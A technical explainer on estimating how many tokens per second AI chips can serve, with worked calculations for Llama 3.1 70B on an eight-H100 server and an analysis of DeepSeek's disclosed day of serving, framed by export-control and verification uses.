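# Estimating AI serving capacity from chips, memory and power

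## What serving capacity is and how a language model is served

The serving capacity of a set of AI chips is the number of tokens per second that they can produce for users of a given model under stated conditions. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes. A conversion in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI, implies that a token averages about three-quarters of an English word. Deployed capability is what the AI systems running on the chips can accomplish. It depends on serving capacity, how able the model is and how many tokens it needs for each task, so two operators with identical chips can differ greatly in deployed capability.

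Few operators publish either quantity. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed how much computing it has had over time, even measured as electrical power. Outsiders can sometimes learn how many chips an operator has bought or how much power its data centre draws, and they have to estimate both quantities from those figures.

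### Who wants the estimates

Export-control agencies have the most immediate use for these estimates. In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports of advanced chips, issued an interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, that covers overseas data centres supplying "significant volumes of compute" to companies from China and certain other countries. BIS (2026) explained in its announcement that cloud services had made it easier to use American chips without importing them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) at one data centre or across several linked ones. TPP measures arithmetic speed, weighted by the number of bits in each operation. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according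 to a TechCrunch figure cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The H100 and the H200 have the same arithmetic speed, so they have the same TPP. The H200 generally writes text faster because it has greater memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second a chip can read from its high-bandwidth memory (HBM). An earlier rule on sales to China uses both measures. Under certain conditions, BIS (2026) offers case-by-case licence review only for chips below 21,000 TPP and below 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Other governments are starting to collect the raw figures. The Vanguard USA reported that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

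The EU AI Act sets thresholds based on the compute used to train a model. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that regulators need rules for running models too, because a developer can get more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. Training compute became a proxy for capability partly because outsiders can detect and count it. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that distillation weakens this proxy, because a small model can learn from a larger one and keep much of its performance. Far more copies of the small model can then run on the same chips, and a record of training compute doesn't show this.

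*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that a state may refuse to limit its own AI if it cannot check that others do the same. The paper divides the checking into two jobs, confirming that declared uses of chips comply with the rules and ruling out undeclared uses. Among other methods, it proposes comparing declared computing with the total an inspector would expect from power meter readings.

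Finally, forecasters convert computing power into numbers of AI workers. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very fast AI progress, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6 per cent of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. Whether such a figure is roughly right depends on how models are served.

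### One request through a server

Suppose a user pastes in a long report and asks for a summary. Software splits the text into tokens and sends them to a server whose memory holds the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. In the first stage, called prefill, the model processes the whole input at once. Each weight a chip fetches from memory is used for thousands of input tokens, so prefill speed is usually limited by how fast the chips can do arithmetic. The model also computes keys and values for each input token, which let it draw on that token when it processes later ones. The server stores these keys and values in the KV cache.

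In the next stage, decode, the model writes its output one token at a time, because each new token depends on those before it. For each token, the chips must read the weights again, along with the KV cache, which grows by one token each time. The chips do little arithmetic per byte read, so memory bandwidth usually limits the speed of decode, and much of the chips' arithmetic capacity sits idle.

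In both stages, a step takes as long as the slower of its arithmetic and its memory reads, because the chips can do the two at the same time. Erdil (2025) starts from this rule in *Inference economics of language models*. The rule leaves out the time that chips spend exchanging partial results when a model is spread over several of them. Erdil includes this time in his fuller model and finds that, beyond a certain number of chips, the communication delay outweighs the gain from sharing the work, so adding chips makes each answer slower.

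Reading all the weights to write one token for one user would be very wasteful, so a server processes many requests together and reads the weights once per step for all of them. The number of requests in a step is the batch size. As long as reading the weights takes longer than the arithmetic, adding requests raises total output without making anyone wait noticeably longer. Erdil shows that once the arithmetic becomes the slower part, a bigger batch slows every user down and adds nothing to total output.

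Speed per user is the number of tokens per second that one user receives. An operator can lower it to increase the system's total output, or raise it by accepting a lower total. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) takes 35 tokens per second as roughly the slowest speed that users find acceptable, after spot checks on commercial services that delivered between about 30 and 60. A capacity estimate that assumes a lower speed may be arithmetically correct and still describe a service that few people would pay for. The minimum acceptable speed could be lower for agents running unattended overnight.

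The KV cache limits how much batching helps. Requests share the weights, but each has its own cache, and the chips must read all of them. A cache's size depends on the length of the text and the design of the model. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, calculate that a single request to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, needs a 19-gigabyte cache at about 4,000 tokens, compared with 350 gigabytes for the weights. At 128,000 tokens, more than GPT-3 could handle, the cache would take 618 gigabytes. Designers have since found ways to store less. At 128,000 tokens, Meta's LLaMA-2 7B would need 69 gigabytes, while its slightly larger successor, Llama 3 8B, would need only 17. Llama 3 8B needs less because several of its attention heads (the parts of the network that use information from earlier text) share one set of keys and values.

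Longer inputs also require more arithmetic in prefill, and the combined effect is large. Epoch AI estimated how many output tokens per second all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce with Kimi K2.6, an openly available Chinese model. The estimate was about 20 billion for requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, but about 500 million with 128,000 tokens of input. An input sixteen times as long cut the output by a factor of forty, so a capacity figure means little without its conditions. Epoch AI cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, where the average request had around 6,000 tokens of input and 800 of output. Coding agents typically send about 25,000 tokens of input.

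Serving capacity also depends on quantisation, which means storing the weights or the KV cache in fewer bits per number. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the bytes in memory to about a quarter and speeds up decoding accordingly, but it can reduce quality. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that higher precision is more accurate but makes inference slower. Patel and Singh report that one widely used method reduces weights to three or four bits with minimal loss. An outsider usually has to guess which precision an operator uses.

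The second choice is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Mixtral 8×7B, for example, has 46.7 billion parameters and uses 12.9 billion per token. The amount of computation depends on the smaller number, but memory has to hold all the parameters. How many of them the chips must read in each step depends on the batch size. A few requests use only a few experts, while a large batch uses nearly all of them, and Epoch AI treats reading the full set of parameters as the realistic case for a busy service.

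### From chips to capability

An observer who starts from hardware has to estimate six quantities in turn: how many chips were bought or how much power is drawn, how many chips are installed and working, what share of those serves users, how many tokens per second the serving chips produce with a given model, how many AI agents run at once, and what those agents can do. An agent here is a model that works through a task in many steps, often calling other software.

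An observer must first know which chips the operator has, because speed differs several times over between generations. Analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match it, usually in arithmetic speed alone. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) divides each chip's rated speed in 8-bit operations by the H100's 1,979 trillion per second, so a GB200 counts as about two and a half H100s. This conversion suits training and prefill, but it can mislead for decode because it ignores memory bandwidth. For example, an H200 counts as exactly one H100 even though it has more memory bandwidth.

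Anyone estimating capacity from power needs to know whether a figure refers to IT power, which is what the computing equipment uses, or facility power, which also includes cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI allows for a ratio of facility power to IT power between 1.1 and 1.7, so a 100-megawatt facility could have anywhere from 59 to 91 megawatts of computing equipment. The number of chips is then the IT power divided by the power each chip draws, including its share of the power used by the server and the network.

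Purchased chips may not be running yet. Epoch AI assumes a lag of between half a quarter and two quarters from sale to operation, though it says detailed evidence is lacking. It estimates that 74 per cent of Meta's own chips were running at the end of 2025, with a range from 62 to 91 per cent. The lag matters more when the stock of chips is growing faster. If the stock quadruples every year, a three-month lag leaves about 30 per cent of it idle at any moment. Chips approved for export may not even have shipped. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes licence records whose entries carry the note "Approved, not shipped". A chip's owner is also not always its user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, and Google and Meta use many of theirs for purposes other than their AI laboratories.

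The third link requires the inference share, which is the part of an operator's computing used to run models rather than for research and training. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that it was about 44 per cent for OpenAI in the autumn of 2025. The share can't be worked out from a chip count, and an operator can change it by reassigning chips. It is also hard to define exactly, because research involves running models too. AI 2027, for example, allocates a fifth of its fictional company's computing to generating training data.

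Estimating tokens per second from the hardware requires the model's total and active parameters, its precision, the size of its KV cache, the length of a typical request, the speed per user, and a rough idea of how well the software uses the hardware. For closed models, even the size is guesswork. Epoch AI's range for GPT-5's active parameters ran from 50 billion to 300 billion, a factor of six, and the other inputs add further uncertainty.

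Dividing a system's total token rate by the rate at which each agent uses tokens gives the number of agents it can serve. A system that produces 100,000 tokens per second can keep 2,000 agents writing at 50 tokens per second each. It can support more if the agents spend part of their time waiting for other software to finish, provided the system has the memory to hold their caches or the time to rebuild them.

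The hardest step is estimating what the agents can do, and hardware figures help least with it. The observer needs to know which tasks the model can complete and how many tokens it uses on each. GPT-5, for instance, translates with far fewer tokens than a human translator's train of thought would contain, but Epoch AI stresses that the models of 2025 failed at some other tasks no matter how much computing they used. The answer can also change without new chips, because an operator can load a better model overnight. The uncertainties from each step compound. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI was 7 million "digital workers" on the tasks its models could already do, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

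### Upper bounds, best estimates and measurements

An interval that wide could not support enforcement. But a monitor may only need to know that the number of agents cannot exceed some limit, rather than the most likely number, and an upper bound on capacity is enough for that. The monitor can calculate this bound by setting each uncertain link to the value that gives the most output: every chip works, every chip serves users, and the hardware runs at its rated speed. The monitor then doesn't need to estimate the inference share or the lag between purchase and use. The BIS threshold is this kind of measure, since it is based on total rated arithmetic rather than what a data centre produces with it.

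A best estimate uses the most plausible value at each step of the calculation and includes a range. It can be modestly or far below the upper bound. For a rack of 72 GB200 chips serving Kimi K2.6 with 8,000-token inputs, Epoch AI calculated about 640,000 output tokens per second under ideal conditions and 400,000 after adjusting its formula to fit 111 benchmark runs of a closely related model. Across all those runs, the ideal formula's results were too high by a factor of five on average, though they were closer at high throughput. Forecasters need the best estimate because they would consistently overestimate capacity if they used the upper bound.

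A measurement shows what a system actually produced. Google, for example, has claimed to process 1.2 billion tokens per second across its products. Epoch AI thinks this very likely includes input tokens. Assuming eight input tokens for every output token, as Epoch does, Google's models would be generating around 130 million tokens per second. Capacity could be higher than the measured rate, since some chips may have been idle. An inspector checking a declaration of past use needs a measurement, not a calculation of what the chips could have done.

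An operator can exceed an estimated upper bound on capacity if the bound rests on wrong assumptions. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them all in one step, which Epoch AI estimates raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. A bound that leaves this technique out may be too low even if it assumes perfect hardware. It may also be too low if it assumes 8-bit weights when the operator uses 4-bit ones, or a large model when a small distilled one would suffice. A bound also covers only the chips that the monitor knows about. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate task, with its own methods and margin of error.

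## One eight-chip server running Llama 3.1 70B

Operators commonly buy H100s in servers of eight, and the capacity of one server is simple enough to calculate by hand. This example uses Meta's openly released Llama 3.1 70B. The model's design is public and it uses all 70 billion parameters for every token, so the main unknowns are request length and software quality.

According to Nvidia's specification sheets, a DGX H100 server has 640 gigabytes of memory across its eight chips. Each chip has a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second, for a total of 26.8 terabytes per second. The listed arithmetic speeds per chip are 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 3,958 trillion at 8 bits, but both assume sparsity, a feature that lets the chip skip weights that are zero. Ordinary language models don't benefit from sparsity, so the usable speeds are half as high, about 989 trillion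 and 1,979 trillion.

### The time for one step

In each decode step, every user in the batch receives one token. Erdil gives the length of a step, for short texts, as

time per step = the larger of pN/B and 2Nb/C

where N is the number of parameters, p the bytes per parameter, B the memory bandwidth, b the batch size and C the arithmetic operations per second. The first term is the time to read the weights. The second is the time for the arithmetic, which takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each user.

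At 16 bits, Llama 3.1 70B has 140 gigabytes of weights, and the eight chips need 5.2 milliseconds to read them. The arithmetic for one user takes less than 0.02 milliseconds. The two terms are equal at the critical batch size,

b* = pC/2B

which comes to about 295 users. The size of the model cancels out, and so does the number of chips, because eight chips have eight times the bandwidth and eight times the arithmetic speed. The precision cancels out too when the chip does its arithmetic at the same precision as the weights. An H100 halves p and doubles C when it goes from 16 bits to 8. With 295 users and very short texts, the formula gives about 56,000 tokens per second at 16 bits.

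### Adding the KV cache

Real requests aren't that short, and the cache changes the answer a great deal. For each token of text it holds

bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per value

where the 2 counts keys and values. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, 8 KV heads and a head dimension of 128, so at 16 bits each token takes up 327,680 bytes, or 0.33 megabytes. The model has 64 attention heads in all, and without the sharing of keys and values among them the cache would be eight times as large. (Some designs compress it much further, DeepSeek's among them, and mixture-of-experts models need a different term for the weights.)

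A user with 8,000 tokens of context has a cache of 2.6 gigabytes. The weights leave 500 gigabytes free, enough for 190 such users. With memory full, the chips have to read all 640 gigabytes of weights and caches in every step, which takes 24 milliseconds at 26.8 terabytes per second. At about 42 steps per second, each user receives 42 tokens per second, and the server produces 8,000 tokens per second in total.

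Memory bandwidth, not arithmetic, is the limit here. Each step for 190 users requires about 30 trillion operations, including the extra ones that attention needs at this length. The chips could do that arithmetic in 4 milliseconds, about a sixth of the time needed to read the memory.

At 64,000 tokens, each cache takes 21 gigabytes, so 23 users fit and total output falls to about 1,000 tokens per second. The speed per user hardly changes, because reading a full memory takes 24 milliseconds whatever it holds. For any long text, the maximum total output is therefore 42 tokens per second multiplied by the number of users who fit.

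The critical batch size isn't useful here beyond about 1,500 tokens of context. Each added user brings more arithmetic and another cache to read, and past that length the extra reading takes longer than the extra arithmetic, so no batch is large enough to make arithmetic the slower part. Erdil likewise concludes that memory bandwidth is always the limit for the Llama family at long contexts. Adding users still raises total output, because they share the weights, but each new user raises it by less than the one before. Even with unlimited memory capacity, this server could not exceed about 10,000 tokens per second at 8,000 tokens of context.

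### Storing the numbers in fewer bits

If the operator stores the weights and the cache at 8 bits, the weights shrink to 70 gigabytes, leaving 570 for caches, and each 8,000-token cache shrinks to 1.3 gigabytes. About 435 users now fit. A step still takes 24 milliseconds because the memory is full again, so the ceiling rises to 18,000 tokens per second.

Storing each number in half the space lets the server hold about 2.3 times as many users. Halving the caches doubles the number of users who fit in a given amount of memory, and halving the weights frees 70 gigabytes, which makes the memory left for caches 14 per cent larger. Multiplying 2 by 1.14 gives 2.28.

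| Bits for weights | Bits for cache | Context in tokens | Users who fit | Ceiling, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 8,000 | 190 | 8,000 |
| 16 | 16 | 64,000 | 23 | 1,000 |
| 8 | 8 | 8,000 | 435 | 18,000 |
| 8 | 8 | 64,000 | 54 | 2,300 |
| 4 | 8 | 8,000 | 460 | 19,000 |
| 4 | 4 | 8,000 | 920 | 39,000 |

Moving to 4-bit weights raises the ceiling by only about 6 per cent if the cache stays at 8 bits, because the weights already take up little of the memory. A 4-bit cache doubles the ceiling. For a busy server with long requests, the precision of the cache therefore matters more than the precision of the weights, though outsiders tend to ask about the weights.

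Whether an operator would accept these formats depends on how much they reduce quality, and at 8 bits the loss is very small. In *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (2024), Kurtic and colleagues tested the 8, 70 and 405 billion parameter versions of Llama 3.1, using more than 500,000 evaluations according to *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026). The 8-bit models kept 99.75 per cent of the original scores on average. Models with 4-bit weights and 16-bit intermediate values (activations) kept 99.36 per cent. The loss can be somewhat larger on a single task. For example, the 8-bit 405B model kept 97.8 per cent of the original score on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge.

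Doing the calculations at 4 bits, rather than only storing the weights that way, reduces accuracy more. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025) applied NVFP4, a 4-bit format that Nvidia's newer chips support, to both weights and activations in Llama 3.1 8B. The model kept about 94 to 96 per cent of its average score, depending on the method, compared with more than 99 per cent at 8 bits. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 85 per cent to between 77 and 80 per cent. The H100 does not support 4-bit arithmetic, so an operator using H100s would store weights at 4 bits and convert them before calculating. The smaller loss from 4-bit weights alone is therefore the better guide to this server's accuracy.

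*HyperQuant* (2026) reports how compressing the cache affects perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Storing the weights of Llama 3.1 8B at 4 bits and calculating at 8 bits raised perplexity from 7.16 to 7.43 in the better of two variants. Storing the cache at 4 bits as well raised it only to 7.50. That is encouraging, because a smaller cache leaves room for more users on a server. But perplexity is an average over all the text, so it could hide a decline in the model's ability to find one detail in a long document, which is where damage to the cache would probably show. An 8-bit format for weights and cache seems sensible for a best estimate, and an upper bound should allow for 4 bits in both.

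The speed gain also tends to be smaller than the saving in bytes. *LLM inference speed of light* (2024) tested a 7 billion parameter model on a single consumer graphics card, using the program llama.cpp. Going from 16 bits per weight to about 4.5 should have made decoding 3.6 times faster, but the measured speedup was 2.6 times. The program reached 82 per cent of the theoretical speed at 16 bits and 58 per cent at 4.5.

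On the other hand, a quantised model needs fewer chips per copy, which can raise throughput more than quantisation itself does. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* points out that the 70B model needs at least two 80-gigabyte chips at 16 bits but fits on one at 4 bits, so the chips no longer have to exchange results.

### Speed per user against total output

The ceilings above apply to a full server. At 16 bits and 8,000 tokens of context, the formula gives 188 tokens per second for a single user. With 64 users, each gets 87 and the server produces 5,600 in total. Going from 128 to 190 users cuts each user's speed from 56 to 42 but raises the total by only about a tenth, so a provider loses little total output by leaving some memory unused.

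These speeds leave out the time the eight chips spend exchanging partial results, which they must do because each chip holds a slice of every layer. Erdil assumes four exchanges per layer, or 320 per step for this model, although small groups of chips can sometimes manage with fewer. Erdil takes a fixed delay from the tuning code of Nvidia's communication software, and it comes to about 9 microseconds per exchange among eight chips. Launching each calculation takes another 4 microseconds. Together these delays add about 4 milliseconds per step, not counting the time to transfer the data. That lengthens the step by a sixth for a full server and nearly doubles it for a single user, where steps are shorter.

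Erdil's fuller model includes these delays and assumes that chips sustain 75 per cent of their rated bandwidth and 70 per cent of their rated arithmetic speed. In this model, an efficient set-up for a 16-bit 70B Llama model at short context is eight H100s serving 127 users at 69 tokens per second each, or about 8,800 tokens per second in total. The simple formula gives 191 tokens per second per user. Reading weights at the sustained rate takes only about half of each step, and communication and launch delays take up most of the rest.

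These delays also determine how many chips per copy give the fastest answers. In a simpler version of the model, with a delay of 1 microsecond per hop between chips, Erdil finds that this number is

(time for one chip to read all the weights ÷ delay per hop across all exchanges)^(2/3)

For Llama 3.1 70B at 16 bits, the reading time is 42 milliseconds and the delay is 0.32 milliseconds, so speed peaks at 234 tokens per second on 26 chips. The same equation gives about 155 tokens per second on eight chips, so using more than three times as many chips raises the speed by 50 per cent. The fuller model, which has longer delays, gives a top speed of only 152 tokens per second, on 24 chips, even with 8-bit weights.

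The same equation gives a rule of thumb for the fastest speed a user can get from a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token). The time per token grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so a model four times larger runs at about half the speed. This is because, at the best number of chips, the time per token grows with the cube root of the weight-reading time and the two-thirds power of the number of layers, and designers usually increase the number of layers roughly with the fourth root of the parameter count. Total output at short context falls faster, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of parameters.

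Erdil checks the rule against two sets of observed speeds. Google's PaLM models, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, took at best 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token on Google's chips. Given the smallest model's time, the rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the larger two. Providers served Llama 3 8B at 400 tokens per second, from which the rule predicts 135 for the 70B model and 56 for the 405B. The leading provider on Nvidia hardware served the 70B model at about 150.

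Erdil warns against overstating the agreement, because several effects that the simple model leaves out seem to cancel. The fuller model couldn't reproduce the leading provider's combination of speed and price for Llama 3.1 70B, even with 8-bit weights, so Erdil concludes that the provider must have used speculative decoding or something similar. If the main model accepts each drafted token with a probability of 80 per cent, a draft of five yields about 3.4 tokens per pass on average. In Nvidia's tests of Llama 3.3 70B on a single H200, drafts from smaller Llama models raised the speed from 51 tokens per second to between 134 and 182. An outsider who times a commercial service and works backwards to the hardware could be wrong by a factor of two or three for this reason alone.

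Estimates differ widely on how much extra chips can speed up output for a single user. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, modelled a chip slightly better than an H100 and found that 128 of them could give a single user of the 70B model about 2,100 tokens per second, many times Erdil's maximum. Most of the difference comes from the assumed delay each time the chips exchange data. Davies and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, assume 1.5 microseconds in large groups, based on what some specialised chips have achieved, while Erdil uses the delays of Nvidia's existing software. Erdil's figures are better suited to estimating the capacity of a present-day H100 server, while those from Davies and colleagues show what better networking might achieve. The two approaches differ much less on total output, because delays matter less when the memory is full. With eight of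 their chips and 4,000 tokens of context, Davies and colleagues get 48,000 tokens per second. The full-memory calculation gives about 43,000 for the same machine at 8 bits.

Serving each user faster reduces a system's total output. Nvidia measured both while running Llama 3.1 70B at 16 bits on four H100s, with short requests of 467 tokens in and 256 out. At four requests per second, each user received about 42 tokens per second and the system generated 973 per second in total. At eight requests per second, the total rose to 1,860, but each user's speed fell to 31 tokens per second. The maximum total was about 4,100 tokens per second, with each user getting 12. At that maximum, users waited nine seconds for the first token if requests arrived without any limit. At Epoch AI's minimum of 35 tokens per second per user, this system would deliver less than half of its maximum output.

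### From the ceiling to a measurement

The published test closest to the 8,000-token example is also Nvidia's. It ran Llama 3.3 70B, which has the same size and design as Llama 3.1 70B, at 8 bits on pairs of H100s. Each request had 8,192 tokens of input and 1,024 of output, and requests arrived as fast as the system could take them. Each chip produced 398 output tokens per second, or about 3,200 for eight chips. The ceiling of 18,000 is nearly six times as high.

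Part of the gap arises because the test split the chips into four pairs, each with its own copy of the weights, which leaves less room for caches than one copy spread over all eight chips. Each request's text also grows as the model writes, to an average of about 8,700 tokens. Accounting for both, and using an 8-bit cache, lowers the ceiling to 10,600.

Prefill accounts for another large part of the gap. The ceiling covers decode only, but the server also had to process eight input tokens for each token it wrote. Processing one request's input takes about 1.2 quadrillion operations, or 78 milliseconds for the whole server at its rated arithmetic speed. This would add little time if the chips could do it while reading memory for other users, but if prefill and decode take turns, their times add up. Chips also don't sustain their rated speeds, which adds to the gap.

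| Assumption added | Server time per request | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of the model, decode only | 56 ms | 18,200 |
| Four copies, longer text | 97 ms | 10,600 |
| Prefill and decode take turns | 175 ms | 5,900 |
| 75% of rated bandwidth, 70% of rated arithmetic | 241 ms | 4,300 |
| Nvidia's measurement | 322 ms | 3,200 |

After these corrections, the estimate is about a third above the measurement, which is a good match but doesn't prove that every step is right. If the test kept its cache at 16 bits, for example, the same steps would give about 2,800, a little below what Nvidia measured. One test isn't enough to distinguish these cases, which is why Epoch AI fitted its formula to many runs. The corrections also show that the server can't reach the decode ceiling on such requests when it does its own prefill. Even if the chips overlapped everything perfectly,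 the arithmetic alone would limit output to about 11,600 tokens per second.

Communication probably explains some of what remains. *TokenWeave*, a blog post on mohakchugh.is-a.dev about a research paper of that name, reports that exchanges between chips take 9 to 23 per cent of total time for a 70B model on eight chips. That figure is second-hand, but Nvidia's own tables also suggest that communication slows the server. In earlier tests of Llama 3.1 70B with 5,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, Nvidia measured 2,457 tokens per second from one copy spread over eight H100s. A pair of H100s produced 920, so four pairs would have produced nearly 3,700. By the memory calculation, the single copy should have been faster, because it stores no duplicate weights. Nvidia cautions that its figures are not the best the hardware can do, and better software might narrow this difference.

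A chip also loses time between calculations, because it runs a model as a long series of small programs, called kernels, and sits idle briefly as each one starts and stops. *Look Ma, No Bubbles!* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, estimates the loss for a 1 billion parameter model on one H100. Bandwidth would allow about 1,350 passes per second, but 112 kernel launches with 5 microseconds of idle time each would cut that to 770. Newer models still lose time in this way. Cohere (2026) reports that vLLM, a widely used serving program, reached only 39 per cent of the bandwidth limit when it ran a small mixture-of-experts model for one user on an H100. These fixed losses take up a larger share of the time when models and batches are small, so such percentages would be too pessimistic for a full server running a 70B model.

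Better software can recover part of the loss. In *We Bought the Whole GPU*, Spector, Juravsky and colleagues (2025) merged all the kernels of Llama 70B into one program for eight H100s, so that the chips could calculate, read memory and communicate at the same time. On a large set of real chat prompts, the program finished about 22 per cent sooner than SGLang, another popular serving program. An outsider who relied on Nvidia's published tables would underestimate the capacity of an operator with software like this.

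Spector and colleagues also tested the arithmetic limit by having the model write 30 tokens in answer to a one-line prompt. The caches hardly matter with texts this short, and at 16 bits the formula predicts about 56,000 tokens per second for any batch above 295. The team measured 18,676 with a batch of 1,024 and 31,516 with a batch of 8,192. The best result was 56 per cent of the ceiling, below the 70 per cent that Erdil assumes. Output kept rising well beyond a batch of 295, where the formula predicts no further gain, because the chips used their time more efficiently when each step contained more work. No commercial service could use the gain from the largest batch, though, because each of the 8,192 users would receive fewer than four tokens per second.

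## DeepSeek's disclosed day of serving in February 2025

Commercial services have quiet hours and requests of varying length, unlike benchmarks such as those on Llama 70B, which run at full load with requests of fixed length. Outsiders can rarely check an estimate of a service's capacity against its actual output. DeepSeek's *Day 6*, an overview that the Chinese AI company published after a week of software releases in early 2025, is an exception. It gives the number of chips that served DeepSeek's main models, V3 and R1, and the number of tokens they handled in 24 hours.

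The disclosed day ran from noon on 27 February to noon on 28 February, Beijing time. On average, DeepSeek used 226.75 nodes (servers) with eight H800s each. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with American export controls. It has the same arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, but slower links between chips. The nodes processed 608 billion input tokens, including 342 billion for which DeepSeek had already stored the KV cache, and generated 168 billion output tokens. Each user received 20 to 22 tokens per second.

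That makes 1,814 chips, fewer than the 2,048 H800s that trained V3 according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). Dividing 168 billion output tokens by the 86,400 seconds in a day gives 1.94 million tokens per second, or about 1,070 per chip. Each answer was generated at 20 to 22 tokens per second, so the service was producing about 90,000 answers at once. DeepSeek doesn't divide the total between V3 and R1, which generates long reasoning before it answers, but the two share one design and so take the same computation per token.

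Nobody outside DeepSeek has audited these numbers, and the company had a reason to look efficient. The same overview advertised a theoretical profit margin of 545 per cent, though it acknowledged that actual revenue was much lower. The best outside evidence for the figures is that another team came close to them on similar hardware.

### Prefill nodes and decode nodes

DeepSeek also reports that each node processes 73,700 input tokens per second during prefill or 14,800 output tokens per second during decode. Multiplying the decode rate by 226.75 nodes gives 3.4 million output tokens per second, which overstates actual output by about 70 per cent.

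DeepSeek runs prefill and decode on separate groups of nodes, so the prefill nodes generate almost no output. The service took in 7.04 million input tokens per second, which requires about 95 nodes at 73,700 tokens per second each. It generated 1.94 million output tokens per second, which requires about 131 nodes at 14,800 each. The total of about 227 nodes is almost exactly the disclosed average. DeepSeek may have calculated the per-node rates from the totals, so the match shows only that the figures are consistent with each other.

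LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), a report by the developers of the serving program SGLang, explains why operators separate prefill from decode. When the same chips do both, each new batch of input interrupts the answers in progress. Separation also lets the operator choose a different number of chips for each stage. DeepSeek runs prefill on groups of four nodes and decode on groups of 18. An outside observer can't see how the nodes are divided between the stages, and the division changes with traffic because longer inputs need more prefill nodes and leave fewer for decode.

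### Expert routing across 144 chips

V3 and R1 are mixture-of-experts models that use 37 billion of their 671 billion parameters for each token. In 58 of the 61 layers, a small router chooses eight of 256 experts for each token, and a ninth, shared expert processes every token. This greatly reduces the arithmetic per token. DeepSeek's decode chips averaged 1,850 tokens per second, while an H800 running a dense model of 671 billion parameters could generate at most 1,475, even at its full rated speed.

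A busy service saves far less on memory reads. Mazurek and Schreiber (2025), in *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model*, calculate how many experts the chips must read in each layer. Their model of DeepSeek's performance, which they developed at the German company Aleph Alpha, assumes that the router uses all experts equally often. For a batch of N tokens, the expected number is then

experts read = 256 × (1 − (31/32)^N)

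because each token has a 31 in 32 chance of missing any given expert. One token uses 8 experts, 32 tokens use about 163, and 128 tokens use about 252. Beyond that point the chips read practically the whole model in every step, and each expert still processes only a few of the tokens. A mixture-of-experts model therefore needs many more simultaneous users than a dense one before it uses the chips efficiently.

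At 8 bits per parameter, the weights take 671 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes of memory in one server, so the model needs at least two servers. DeepSeek uses many more, spreading the experts over the 144 chips of a decode group so that each chip holds two routed experts and the shared one for each layer. The disclosed rates imply about 88 users per chip, or 12,700 in a group, and each expert receives an average of about 400 tokens per step. An operator with few users couldn't reach this efficiency with any software.

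Spreading the experts across many chips creates a lot of traffic between them. In each layer, a token's intermediate values travel to as many as nine experts and the results travel back. By Mazurek and Schreiber's formula, the traffic is 11.8 megabytes per output token. DeepSeek hides most of the delay by dividing each batch in two and calculating with one half while the other is in transit. Popular experts also slow the system, because the whole group of chips has to wait for the busiest one. DeepSeek keeps 32 extra copies of experts to even out the load. In LMSYS's tests, this kind of balancing raised decode output by a factor of 2.5.

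### A smaller cache, and one that DeepSeek reuses

The design feature that matters most for the estimate is multi-head latent attention. In place of keys and values for each head or group of heads, DeepSeek's models store one compressed vector of 512 numbers per layer, plus 64 numbers that carry position, and work from these for all 128 heads. At two bytes per number, the cache takes

2 × (512 + 64) × 61 = 70,272 bytes per token

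or about 70 kilobytes. Full keys and values for 128 heads would take about 4 megabytes. Mazurek and Schreiber give 516 kilobytes for Llama 3.1 405B, a smaller model than V3 with a cache more than seven times as large. An observer who guessed the cache from the number of parameters would therefore be badly wrong.

DeepSeek reports an average cache length of 4,989 tokens per output token. A cache of that length takes up 350 megabytes per user, compared with 2.6 gigabytes for the 405B Llama model.

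DeepSeek also reduces prefill computation by reusing caches. Many requests begin with text that the service has already processed, such as the earlier turns of a conversation or a standard set of instructions. DeepSeek stores the caches for such text on disk and loads them instead of computing them again. On the disclosed day, these caches covered 56 per cent of input tokens. The rate of 73,700 input tokens per second includes cached tokens; excluding them, each prefill node processed about 32,200 tokens per second.

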